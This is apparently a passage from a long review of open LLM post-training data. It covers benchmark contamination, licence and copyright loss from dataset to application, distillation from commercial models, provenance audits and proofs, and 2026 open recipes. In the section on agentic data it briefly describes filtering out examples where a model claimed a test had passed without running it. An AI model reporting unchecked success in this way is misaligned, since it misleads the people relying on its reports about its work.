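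This study's weakness is how it chose the leaked questions. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before the training and correctly after it, which assumes much of what they wanted to show. They also counted Minerva, another maths benchmark, as contaminated because its score had changed so much. Yet in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen was given the first 60% of each Minerva question and reproduced the rest for only 0.4% of them. A large gain on questions the model can't recite suggests something besides memorised text was involved.

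### What models with public data add

Evidence from Olmo models suggests that random rewards can work without leaked questions. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two Olmo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, on the same answers with the same random rewards. They then tested both on newly generated school maths problems. When the midtraining checkpoint had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9.

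The results varied widely between runs. The midtraining checkpoint started at 13.5%, and its best run reached 80.0% with the other set of answers, but its average gain with those answers was only 4.5 points. The averages are a better guide than the best of 16 runs.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised a midtraining checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. The random tokens contained no question whose answer the model could have remembered.

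Mao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. Copied test questions can't fully explain their results, since the test problems were new. But Olmo 2's midtraining data was chosen to include many examples of specific tasks, so the model may have practised similar problems. That would be training on the test task rather than contamination in the narrow sense.

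Ai2 designed Olmo 3 RL-Zero, the variant that skips SFT and preference tuning, partly to make such questions easier to study. Ettinger and colleagues trained separate versions for maths, coding, following precise instructions and general chat, plus one on a mixture of all four. They released the prompts and code as a common test bed for reinforcement learning methods. If random rewards improve this model on a benchmark, a researcher can search the training text for the benchmark's questions instead of inferring a leak from the model's behaviour.

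The team write that checking the prompts against the base model's training text is meant to "guarantee" a study free of leakage. That claim is too strong, because their n-gram search misses most rewordings. RL-Zero can help separate copied text from other causes, but it can't show what happened in Qwen, whose data is still unpublished.

### How much a detector can prove

An AUROC of 70% is modest support for accusing a developer of contamination. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width. With a threshold that flags only 5% of unseen questions, the detector will catch about 18% of the seen ones. On a test of 30 questions, it would flag one or two if none had leaked and five or six if all had. Setting that threshold also requires comparable questions that the model has definitely not seen, and an outsider may not have any.

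A positive result can still be strong evidence of contamination. Chance can't explain how Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word, especially since it completed none of the newer questions. This establishes that the model had been exposed to MATH-500 questions, but not how many points the exposure added, whether the developer knew about it, or whether it caused a particular gain in later training.

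A negative result is much less informative. In Wang and colleagues' study, contaminated models kept their inflated scores while most detectors' performance fell towards chance, and Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models appeared uncontaminated until further training. For this reason, Wang and colleagues ask developers to release intermediate checkpoints, as Ai2 does, so that outsiders can test a model before later training stages weaken the evidence.

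Fully open models are also useful for checking contamination detectors, because it is known which questions they were trained on. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model can give correct answers when its written reasoning is cut off. The study used 700 questions from MATH's training portion, which Ai2 had openly used to train both Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. Olmo 3 7B Instruct got 22.1% right, compared with a reference score of 17.0%, which gave a 99.2% confidence in contamination. For Olmo 2, the same measure gave only 87.9%, though two other measures gave at least 99.5%. Because both models had seen the questions, this check shows that the method can detect real exposure, but not how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

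## Licences from dataset to application, 2025 and 2026

The Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit checked the licences of datasets, but restrictions can also be lost later, when people train models on the data and build products on those models. Suppose a university releases 20,000 medical questions for non-commercial use only. A student fine-tunes a model on them and uploads it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models, under an Apache 2.0 label, which allows commercial use. A start-up relies on the label and builds a paid app on the model. Because the student's label omits the university's restriction, the start-up can't learn of it from the model's licence.

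### How often restrictions disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face up to April 2025. They then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python code that names them. They kept only projects whose code loads or runs one of these models, which excluded those that mention one only in a comment. This left nearly 140,000 projects, and they used a scanner to record the licences in each.

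Of the models trained on datasets with a non-commercial licence, 20.7% kept such a licence, as did 6.7% of the applications built on models that had one. If the two steps were independent, about 1.4% of chains from dataset to application would keep the restriction throughout. Share-alike licences were kept less often, by 3.9% of models and 1.7% of applications.

A changed licence isn't always a breach, so the team also built a rule engine, LicenseRec, to look for actual conflicts. It breaks each licence into permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict if one requires something the other prohibits, such as sharing the source code with every copy. For ordinary software licences, the engine uses an existing compatibility table. The team added the official Creative Commons rules and manually worked through the licences written specifically for AI models.

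The table compares its results with those from the compatibility table behind the EU's Licensing Assistant, a public tool for choosing licences.

| Step | Links checked | In conflict | In conflict by the EU table | Conflicts LicenseRec could resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 78.0% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 86.4% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | – |

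"Resolve" means the engine found at least one licence the developers could have used instead. The engine lists the licences compatible with each component and keeps those that appear on every list. If one model fits an application under MIT, Apache 2.0 or the GPL, and another fits only the GPL, the engine recommends the GPL. No developer in the study changed a licence, and a company might have good reasons to refuse the one suggested. Some conflicts can't be resolved this way. A start-up that wants to sell its app can't remove a model's non-commercial restriction by changing the app's licence, and would have to use a different model.

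In 85% of the conflicts behind the 35.5% figure, the model has a licence written for AI and the application has a permissive one such as MIT. Jewitt and colleagues explain that AI licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. Without these conflicts, the conflict rate would be about 5%.

Some of these cases are probably not breaches. Code that loads a model by name often downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. The developer has then arguably not distributed the model, and the MIT licence covers only the developer's own code. The EU table, however, undercounts breaches because it has no rules for AI licences. The 35.5% is therefore better understood as the share of links that need checking than as the share that break a licence.

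### Labels without licence files

Permissive licences have conditions too. Anyone who redistributes material under MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause has to pass on the licence text and the existing copyright notices. In a second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether datasets and models labelled with these licences include the files that a user would need to pass on.

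Most chains could not be traced because few models named their training data. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 7.1% named a training dataset in their metadata, while 29.6% named the model they were built on. In 28,724 chains, the dataset, model and application each had one of the three permissive labels.

An item counted as fully compliant if a scanner found at least 90% of the licence's text in its files, along with at least one copyright notice, such as "Copyright 2024" followed by an organisation's name.

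| Item | Number checked | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The gap probably comes from the design of the two sites. GitHub users expect a separate licence file in every project, while Hugging Face users usually enter the licence as a label at the top of the description page. Large organisations do much the same as individuals. Only 7 of the 462 items from the audit's 15 most-followed verified organisations were fully compliant. Ai2 did better than most, but included the licence text with only 5.1% of its items.

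The researchers argue that a missing licence text can leave users without clear permission. This seems a little strong for the common case, where an owner who chose the MIT label plainly meant to let people use the work. Users can find the standard licence text in a minute. The copyright notice is harder to replace, because nobody else can be sure whom it should name. Open Assistant's conversations, one of Tülu 3's sources, include the full Apache 2.0 text but name no copyright holder. Apache 2.0 requires people to keep the notices they receive, so someone who received none has arguably met that requirement. The audit's definition of compliance is thus stricter than what the licence requires of a downstream user.

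Models and applications rarely kept copyright notices, even when those notices were complete. Of 58 links from a fully compliant dataset to a model, 16 kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from a fully compliant model to an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. The second figure has the same weakness as the 2025 audit, because an application that only downloads a model may not have to reproduce its notice.

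The legal risk also differs between the two steps. It is unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds someone who trains a model on the data, because American developers can claim fair use. Jewitt and colleagues contrast two cases from 2025. One court rejected that defence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, where the product arguably competed with the source of its training material, while another largely accepted it in Kadrey v. Meta. The law is clearer for people who distribute a model or an application. American courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences, and in 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL.

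Passing on licence and source information takes little work. The Hugging Face page for Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT* (2024) lists the training dataset and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, and includes a notice file. A developer can use the page to trace the model to its data and base model.

### What Olmo 3's filter can prevent

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences from the SFT data, so nobody could lose those restrictions later in the chain. The student in the example above could not have mislabelled the medical questions if those questions had never been in the training set.

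The filter lets Ai2 release the finished model under a simpler licence. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, with none of the extra conditions that Tülu 3 inherited from Llama. The card also describes the model as "intended for research and educational use". Because Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, this phrase seems to state a purpose rather than a condition, though a cautious company might still ask Ai2 to confirm that.

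A filter based on licences doesn't settle what to do about answers written by another company's model.

### Answers from other companies' models

Much of Tülu 3's new training data came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ai2 relied mainly on QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 for Olmo 3's thinking data. Alibaba released QwQ-32B under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so there is little doubt that people may train on these two models' answers.

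The part of Olmo 3's data with doubtful licensing comes from OpenAI's models. Ettinger and colleagues replaced some answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, a better model, but OpenAI's terms still apply. In midtraining, they also used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write the thinking traces for two new datasets, and GPT-4.1 to edit a maths collection of about 850 million tokens. Developers who use their own post-training data with the Olmo 3 base model therefore still depend on text from OpenAI's models.

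Leaving this material out would have reduced performance. In a small trial, one of the two new datasets raised scores by about 14 points on a maths benchmark, 14 on HumanEval and 20 on MBPP.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on training competing models are part of their contracts with customers, so they don't bind someone who only downloads Ai2's data. If a company has its own OpenAI account, the ban may cover OpenAI's answers wherever the company found them. It is unclear whether a free research model from a non-profit counts as a competitor.

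Some developers put conditions on the use of a model's answers in the model's licence rather than in a website's terms. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's answers to begin that model's name with "Llama". Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk*, an older licence, contains a definition that covers training another model on synthetic data from the licensed one. Such conditions are harder to miss than a website's terms because the licence comes with the weights. But someone who downloads only a file of answers still doesn't receive the licence.

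The strictest response is to avoid answers from commercial models with restrictive terms. *Multi-SFT* (2026) describes a collection of 13 fine-tuning datasets in English, Italian, French, Spanish and German. The collection excludes any dataset whose description page, code repository or paper mentioned such a model, whatever the dataset's own licence. It includes translations of some of the remaining datasets and, for others, new answers written by models with suitable licences.

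Tülu 3's data would fail this test because Ai2 says which models it used, while a dataset whose makers did not disclose using GPT-4o would pass. The rule is sensible for a company that wants to show it took care, but it favours poorly documented datasets.

### The accusation of industrial-scale distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is common and not in itself illegal, but it became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique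 in talks that July.

The accusation also makes it less clear that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are safe teacher models. If their makers had trained them on answers from American models, Olmo 3 would have learned from those answers indirectly. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI's terms cover such indirect use.

Researchers have begun to develop tests for distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, the method measures how much more the later version favours that teacher's answers than the earlier one did, then picks the teacher with the largest increase. It identified the right teacher with near-perfect accuracy in the paper's tests. The method needs the earlier version, which Ai2 publishes but many companies don't.

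*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that one method of identifying a model's teacher, which looks for typical sentence patterns, has no built-in way to reject all the candidates, so it will name a teacher even if the real one isn't on the list. The paper's own method needs only current texts from the model and the candidate teachers.

Even a correct match would not show how a developer got the answers. A model trained on Tülu 3's public data should show traces of GPT-4o even if its developer never used OpenAI's service. To prove a breach of contract, OpenAI would need other evidence, such as account records.

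### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the timetable in the Act, this duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from this one.

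The Commission's template for training-data summaries, published in July 2025, covers every stage of training, including post-training. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used and state whether they trained on synthetic data. If they did, they have to say which models on the market produced it, so the summary should reveal a teacher model such as GPT-4.1. The summary doesn't have to list every work used, and it doesn't certify that the provider had permission to use any of them.

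The rule will have little effect on most of the chains in the two audits. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes an existing model generally counts as a new provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few models on Hugging Face come close to that threshold.

### Statistical fingerprints of training data

Developers write these summaries themselves, so the owner of a dataset may want to check them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, propose a test for an owner who can only query the suspect model. The test checks whether the model's answers as a whole resemble the owner's dataset, whereas membership inference looks for a particular text.

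1. The auditor collects about 2,000 answers. The first prompts are blank or neutral, because a medical question would draw medical language from any model. The auditor then makes slightly altered versions of the model's own answers and uses them as further prompts.
2. The auditor works out which words are typical of each set of texts. A word's score is √f × log(f / g), where f is its frequency in the set and g its frequency in ordinary language.
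3. The auditor calculates how similar the two sets are in meaning, giving more weight to passages with typical words, and divides the result by a penalty for differences in vocabulary.
4. If the final score is reliably above 0.5, the auditor concludes that the developer used the data.

Suppose "arrhythmia" makes up 1% of the words in a medical dataset and 0.01% in ordinary language. With natural logarithms, its score is √0.01 × log(100) = 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46. A word that is 100 times rarer in both sources has the same ratio but scores only 0.046, so a few unusual words can't dominate the result.

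The vocabulary penalty separates datasets on the same subject. In one test, the researchers trained a small Pythia model on medical articles. On meaning alone, its answers scored 0.785 against those articles and 0.758 against an unrelated set of medical flashcards. Penalties of 1.003 and 1.845 reduced these to final scores of 0.783 and 0.411, and only the first is above the threshold.

The method still worked when the researchers tried to hide the source by paraphrasing the data, or by training one model on it and distilling that model into another. It detected 95.6% of real uses and wrongly flagged 4.4% of models that had not used the data, averaged over a range of suitable thresholds. It also identified the data used to fine-tune a version of GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial OpenAI model.

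Those rates are probably optimistic, since Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same datasets they tested on. They trained their main test models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, on specialised medical or legal text, typically 7,000 examples from one source. Tülu 3's mix has more than a dozen sources, and 7,000 examples would be less than 1% of it. The study doesn't test such a mixture, where one source's fingerprint could easily be lost among the others.

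The test also poses a privacy risk. To reconstruct a model's training data, an auditor has to draw out text that resembles it, which may include patients' details. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same technique to extract private information.

### Cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning

A cooperative developer could provide stronger evidence with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the data that went into it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to training.

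Before training, the developer computes a hash of every example together with its source and licence. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the original changes. The developer combines these hashes into one and publishes it, which commits the developer to that dataset without revealing its contents. During training, the system produces a proof that each update used examples from that dataset and followed the declared settings, then merges the proofs into a single file. An auditor can check this file against the published hash and confirm limits such as "no more than 5% medical examples".

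The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took under 0.2 seconds to verify, but producing it took 16.8 seconds for each update in the faster of the two main settings. At that rate, proving the roughly 14,700 updates in the 8B Tülu 3 model's SFT would take nearly three days, compared with six hours for the training itself.

Even this estimate is far too low. Ai2 trained the whole model, whereas Akgül and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They say proofs for full fine-tuning still require a lot of computation. Doubling the text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens also made each proof take 2.4 times as long, and Olmo 3's thinking traces can be several times longer than 4,096 tokens.

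Results from another system suggest that proving can take much longer, even with LoRA. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that proving one update on a single example takes 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Akgül and colleagues report a much lower figure, even though their updates used 64 examples each. It is hard to tell why, because their description of the experiments doesn't name the base model. At *VeriLoRA*'s speed for the smaller model, proving two passes through Tülu 3's SFT data on one processor would take about seven years.

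*zkLLMPoT* (2026) tries to avoid the work of proving every update by certifying the outcome of training. It reports certifying a much larger model in less time than earlier systems needed for one update of a small one. But the benchmark used artificial numbers and took only the model's dimensions from real systems, so it shows how fast the calculation could be without showing that anyone has certified a real training run.

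Even a faster proof would not show whether the licences are valid, because in Akgül and colleagues' system the developer enters the licence of each example. If someone has labelled non-commercial medical questions Apache 2.0, the proof will correctly show that the developer used only examples with that label. An auditor would have to check the university's original release to find the mistake.

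## Open recipes in 2026

In 2026 several developers published post-training recipes that partly reuse Ai2's data but handle thinking traces, test questions and licences differently.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two fully open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, which is led by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and accept images and speech as well as text. NVIDIA introduced its Nemotron 3 family in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The largest model in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, built mainly for maths and web search.

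| | Apertus 1.5 | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | ZGCM-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training stages | SFT, SFT on long documents, RLVR, DPO, then training on a published charter (8B only) | SFT and reinforcement learning, including RLHF | SFT, then reinforcement learning; the reported scores come from the SFT model |
| Size of the data | 3.71 million text examples for SFT, plus images and speech | About 23 million examples for all of post-training (version 3.5) | 4.92 million examples for SFT |
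| Sources | Named public datasets, with many new answers from open-weight models | Synthetic and curated data | Public datasets and answers from other models |
| Released | Weights after each stage, data, code | Weights, code, much of the data | Weights after each stage, data, code, training logs |
| Removal of test questions | N-grams, 595 benchmarks, some checks by hand | Similarity search and a model as judge, 30 benchmarks (version 3.5) | 8-grams, more than 50% overlap |
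| Licence rule | No non-commercial, research-only or share-alike data | Terms differ between datasets | None described for the SFT data |
| Main gap | No check for opt-outs on some image data | Part of the training data unreleased | Few SFT sources named, no count of removed examples |

Liquid AI's LFM2 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, two families of small models from 2025, went through similar post-training stages. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT, length-normalised preference tuning and model merging. Liquid AI released the weights and software for running them on phones and laptops, but its list of releases includes no training data. SmolLM3's SFT collection, SmolTalk2, is public, so the Apertus team could take 653,834 multilingual examples from it, about 18% of their text data for SFT.

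### Which examples get a thinking trace

Training on long traces makes a model better at maths but can make it worse at following instructions. Xu and colleagues measured this by training the 8B model on the same conversations with and without traces. With thinking turned on, the model trained with traces scored 7 to 18 points higher on maths but 12 to 14 points lower on IFEval and Multi-IF, a related multi-turn test. The lower scores were mostly because about a quarter of its traces fell into repetition and never reached an answer.

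The team added traces only where the model seemed to need them. They trained a trial version of the 8B model without traces and had it attempt each checkable prompt eight times. A prompt kept a plain answer if at least one attempt was right, and got a trace with a verified result if all eight were wrong. About 99% of the instruction-following prompts got no trace, compared with 12% to 38% in the four maths datasets.

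This rule favours plain answers. A problem that the model gets wrong nine times out of ten will still go into the training data without a reasoning trace more often than not, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

The ZGCM team also mixed examples with and without traces and found that too many long traces hurt instruction following. They don't give the proportions they tried. Their finished model scored higher than Olmo 3 Think 7B on AIME 2025 (73.3% vs. 64.6%) but lower on IFEval (75.4% vs. 88.2%).

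### Preference pairs from the current model

The Tülu 3 team dropped online DPO, which makes new preference pairs during training, after it failed to improve maths. Xu and colleagues had more success with it. They took prompts from Ai2's preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct and discarded the answers. For each prompt, the 8B model wrote 12 new answers, a Qwen model scored their helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

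Online DPO raised an SFT model's IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, while ordinary DPO on pairs from a pool of 24 models left the same model at 80.0. This is good evidence that on-policy data helps, at least with following instructions. But at 70B, online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers, so the team ran ordinary DPO first.

The 8B model scored 89.6 on IFEval after reinforcement learning followed by online DPO. The team report that the released version, which also went through the charter training, follows instructions better than all the models they compared it with. Part of that lead probably comes from training on constraints from IFEval, which they added to their SFT and reinforcement learning prompts, as Ai2 had done.

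### ZGCM-1's mixing experiments

ZGCM-1's SFT set has 4,921,933 examples. General data makes up 96.46% and covers instructions, knowledge, maths, science, code and dialogue. The other 3.54% is agentic data, which trains a model to use tools over many steps.

To test how strictly to filter, the team trained the same base model on three versions of a smaller pool. The table's last column averages the five tests other than BigBench-Hard.

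| Filtering | Examples | Average of 6 tests | BigBench-Hard | Average of the other 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 2.08 million | 67.8 | 58.5 | 69.6 |
| Doubtful examples removed | 1.83 million | 68.0 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| Only the best examples kept | 1.15 million | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.9 |

The whole gain from filtering comes from BigBench-Hard. The least filtered version did best on the other five tests, which weakens the team's conclusion that quality matters more than volume. The HumanEval+ score fell from 73.8 to 67.6 under the strictest filter. The experiment still shows that a team can drop nearly half of such a pool with little loss in performance, which fits the earlier studies of Tülu 3's mix.

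The team also compared training on general data first and agentic data afterwards with mixing the two throughout. Mixing gave better results, and the team used it for the final model, but they report no scores for the comparison.

The ZGCM team name few of the public datasets behind the SFT set. They kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate reasoning examples. The candidates were probably Ai2's Dolci Think SFT set for the 7B model, which has almost the same number of examples (2,268,468). If so, the team discarded more than 40% of Ai2's data.

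### How each team removed test questions

The ZGCM team deleted any training example with more than 50% 8-gram overlap with a test prompt or reference answer. This rule is stricter than Tülu 3's because it has no 2% allowance for lightly contaminated datasets and also covers reference answers.

It is unclear, though, whether the 50% is a share of the test question or of the training example. Suppose a training example contains a full 100-token test question but is 5,000 tokens long because of its thinking trace. The overlap is 100% of the question but only 2% of the example. If the team measured the share of the training example, the rule would miss exact copies of test questions in the long examples that make up much of a reasoning dataset.

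Xu and colleagues used the same 50% threshold and a much longer list of benchmarks. The list evidently included translated tests, because the search found translated questions, and n-grams can't match those to an English original. The search flagged 9,114 examples in PangeaInstruct, a multilingual dataset, and about 71 of the 100 the team checked by hand were real test questions. In EuroBlocks, another multilingual set, nearly all the removed examples were harmless. The team accepted losing harmless examples to be surer of catching the real copies.

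Matching text did not work for examples with images, because thousands of unrelated examples share the same template question. The team instead compared compact fingerprints of the training images with those of about 950,000 benchmark images. This caught near-copies of ordinary photographs, but it also confused different satellite or medical images with one another because they often look alike.

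NVIDIA's search for version 3.5 covered fewer benchmarks but could also find paraphrases. It removed 20,671 examples, 14,793 of them from the SFT data and the rest from the reinforcement learning data. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, these matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks. On average, each leaked question matched about 11 training examples. NVIDIA removed them not only for fair comparison but also because developers use benchmark scores to decide which checkpoint to keep, and inflated scores can lead them to keep a worse model.

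### Licence rules

Ai2 removed data with non-commercial or unclear licences from Olmo 3's SFT data. The Apertus team excluded share-alike data as well. From collections with mixed licences, the team selected the parts with approved licences instead of relying on the licence stated for the whole collection. It also removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including copies made before the opt-out.

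An opt-out rule is much weaker than asking for permission. In MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, excluding the sites that had opted out removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites that appeared in the team's records of crawler rules would have removed about 96%, so most of the data the team kept came from sites whose wishes it didn't know.

The disclosure required by the EU makes the rule easier to check. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) repeats that the data excludes share-alike licences, but lists one speech dataset, People's Speech, as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY". The summary states that the team used only the compliant parts of two other mixed collections, but has no such note for People's Speech. The entry could therefore indicate a breach of the rule or be an incomplete description.

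NVIDIA's terms vary from one dataset to the next. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which extends Nemotron 3 Ultra to olympiad problems, comes with SFT and reinforcement learning data under CC BY 4.0 and models under OpenMDW. But *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset that contains much text generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset must therefore follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licence agreements. A developer who wants to release weights under plain Apache 2.0 would have to leave it out.

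### What an agentic example contains

An ordinary SFT example has a prompt and an answer. An agentic example records a whole piece of work, including what the tools returned. ZGCM-1's examples of web research contain:

- an instruction that sets out the model's role
- definitions of two tools, one that searches the web and one that extracts information from a page
- the user's question
- a series of steps, in each of which the model calls a tool and receives the result
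- the final answer.

Suppose a user asks which of two libraries opened first. The model searches for both, opens a page about each, stating that the goal is to find the opening date, and compares the dates. During SFT, only the model's own reasoning, tool calls and answer count towards the loss. If the search results counted too, the model would learn to invent them instead of waiting for them.

Software examples follow the same pattern, but the tools run commands and edit files. NVIDIA also publishes single-step software examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study that used them for training, describes prompts that contain a bug report and some of the program's code. The model has to find the files to change, propose a fix or write a test that reproduces the bug.

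If a program can check the finished work, a team can discard the examples that fail. Xu and colleagues chose tool-use datasets whose recorded actions someone had run, and dropped those that only a language model had judged. They also added tool definitions to 131,557 conversations that needed no tool, so that the model would learn not to use tools when it doesn't need them.

The ZGCM team had 30,014 software examples from working environments and chose another 30,000 from a pool of 318,115 examples that had no such environment. In the second group, they rejected any example in which the model claimed a test had passed without running it. Training on such claims would teach a model to report success without checking.

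These examples didn't make ZGCM-1 good at programming. The best version the team tested solved only 2 of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and 2 of 89 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line. ZGCM-1 did better on WebWalkerQA, a test of web research, where it answered 63.1% of questions correctly.

### New provenance and leakage problems

The tool results in an agentic example were written by other people. One record may contain passages from ten websites or several files from someone's program, each with its own licence, and a licence on the dataset can't cover them all. Leaving the results out of the loss doesn't solve this, because anyone who publishes the dataset still redistributes the text. During midtraining, the ZGCM team trained the model to predict the tool results too.

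Recorded work can also contain private information. From the pool of 318,115 software examples, the ZGCM team removed 35,259 that included private file paths and 1,361 that seemed to contain passwords or keys.

It can also be hard to tell which model generated the training examples. The ZGCM team collected command-line examples from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. They give counts for one set of 22,309 examples, but used that set in a later experiment, not in the main SFT run. Subtracting the web research and software examples from the main run's agentic data leaves about 74,000. These were presumably command-line examples, but the team don't say how many came from Claude, whose maker forbids customers to train competing models on its output.

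Leaks are harder to find because a test answer can enter through a tool. A model that searches the web while producing training data may open a page that discusses a benchmark question. The question then appears deep in a long record, where a search of user prompts won't find it. In a software benchmark, the leak may be the corrected code, which shares no wording with the bug report used as the question.

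Holding out whole sources is a better way to keep test questions out of training data than matching text. The ZGCM team's own benchmark asks a model to find a described function in a compiled program. The team tested on ten software projects and kept all ten out of the training data. This works for a new benchmark but would be harder for an old one built on popular projects, whose code is in almost every training set.

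### Mozilla's count of open releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined "sixteen notable open releases" and found that none includes the data recipe that the open-source definition requires. Mozilla counts a model as open if people can download its weights, unless it states otherwise, so the finding describes prominent open-weight models, not projects that set out to be fully open.

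Mozilla's assessment of sixteen models doesn't rule out the existence of a complete recipe. Its introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code, a description that fits Apertus. Either Mozilla left that model out of the sixteen or it judged the release against a stricter standard. For its standard, Mozilla prints the ten points of the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative wrote for software and which don't mention training data. The requirement for detailed information about data comes from the same organisation's separate definition of open-source AI, published in 2024.

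### Ai2 since Olmo 3

Ai2 followed Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 and Olmo Hybrid, which both reused Olmo 3's post-training data. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced a week of four releases. The first was Olmicro, a set of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, meant for studying how abilities develop during training. According to the announcement, the others are agents for research and web navigation and a multimodal model with new spatial abilities.

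Ai2 doesn't present any of the four as a new general post-training recipe, so its latest still seems to be Olmo 3's. Lambert, who helped lead that work, has since left Ai2. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that he never got another large post-training project going after Olmo 3. He also thinks fully open recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and are falling further behind.

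Mozilla found that the best open model trails the closed leader by only three points on a general index, but the leading open-weight models come from companies that don't publish their recipes.

### Why developers withhold or publish data

Companies rarely explain at length why they withhold data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" when it declined to describe GPT-4's dataset in the model's technical report (2023). The competitive argument is that good data takes a lot of work to produce, and a rival could copy released data without doing that work. NVIDIA credits nearly 70 people for the pretraining data of Nemotron 3 alone.

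Disclosing training data can also invite lawsuits. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source, and the writers who sued in Kadrey v. Meta cited that disclosure in their complaint. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that saying less is safer. But the case also supports disclosure, because without the paper the writers might never have learned that Meta had used their books.

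Supporters of publication have different aims. Xu and colleagues call language models infrastructure, and want public institutions to build them openly so that countries don't depend on a few providers. The ZGCM team wants outsiders to be able to study why a model behaves as it does, which they can't do if filtering rules and training records stay secret. Lambert argues in his Harvard lecture that closed development leaves a few groups in control of a very powerful technology. He also argues in Interconnects that society needs neutral experts who understand how these systems work, and that they can't learn this if all the research happens inside companies.

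The scientific argument has the most direct evidence, since Ai2 corrected the ZebraLogic leak only after outsiders searched its public data. The competitive argument is also sound, but it applies mainly to companies that sell access to models. Ai2, the Swiss universities and Zhongguancun Academy don't depend on such sales. NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so it gains when more people train models, which may be why it publishes more of its data than other large companies do.
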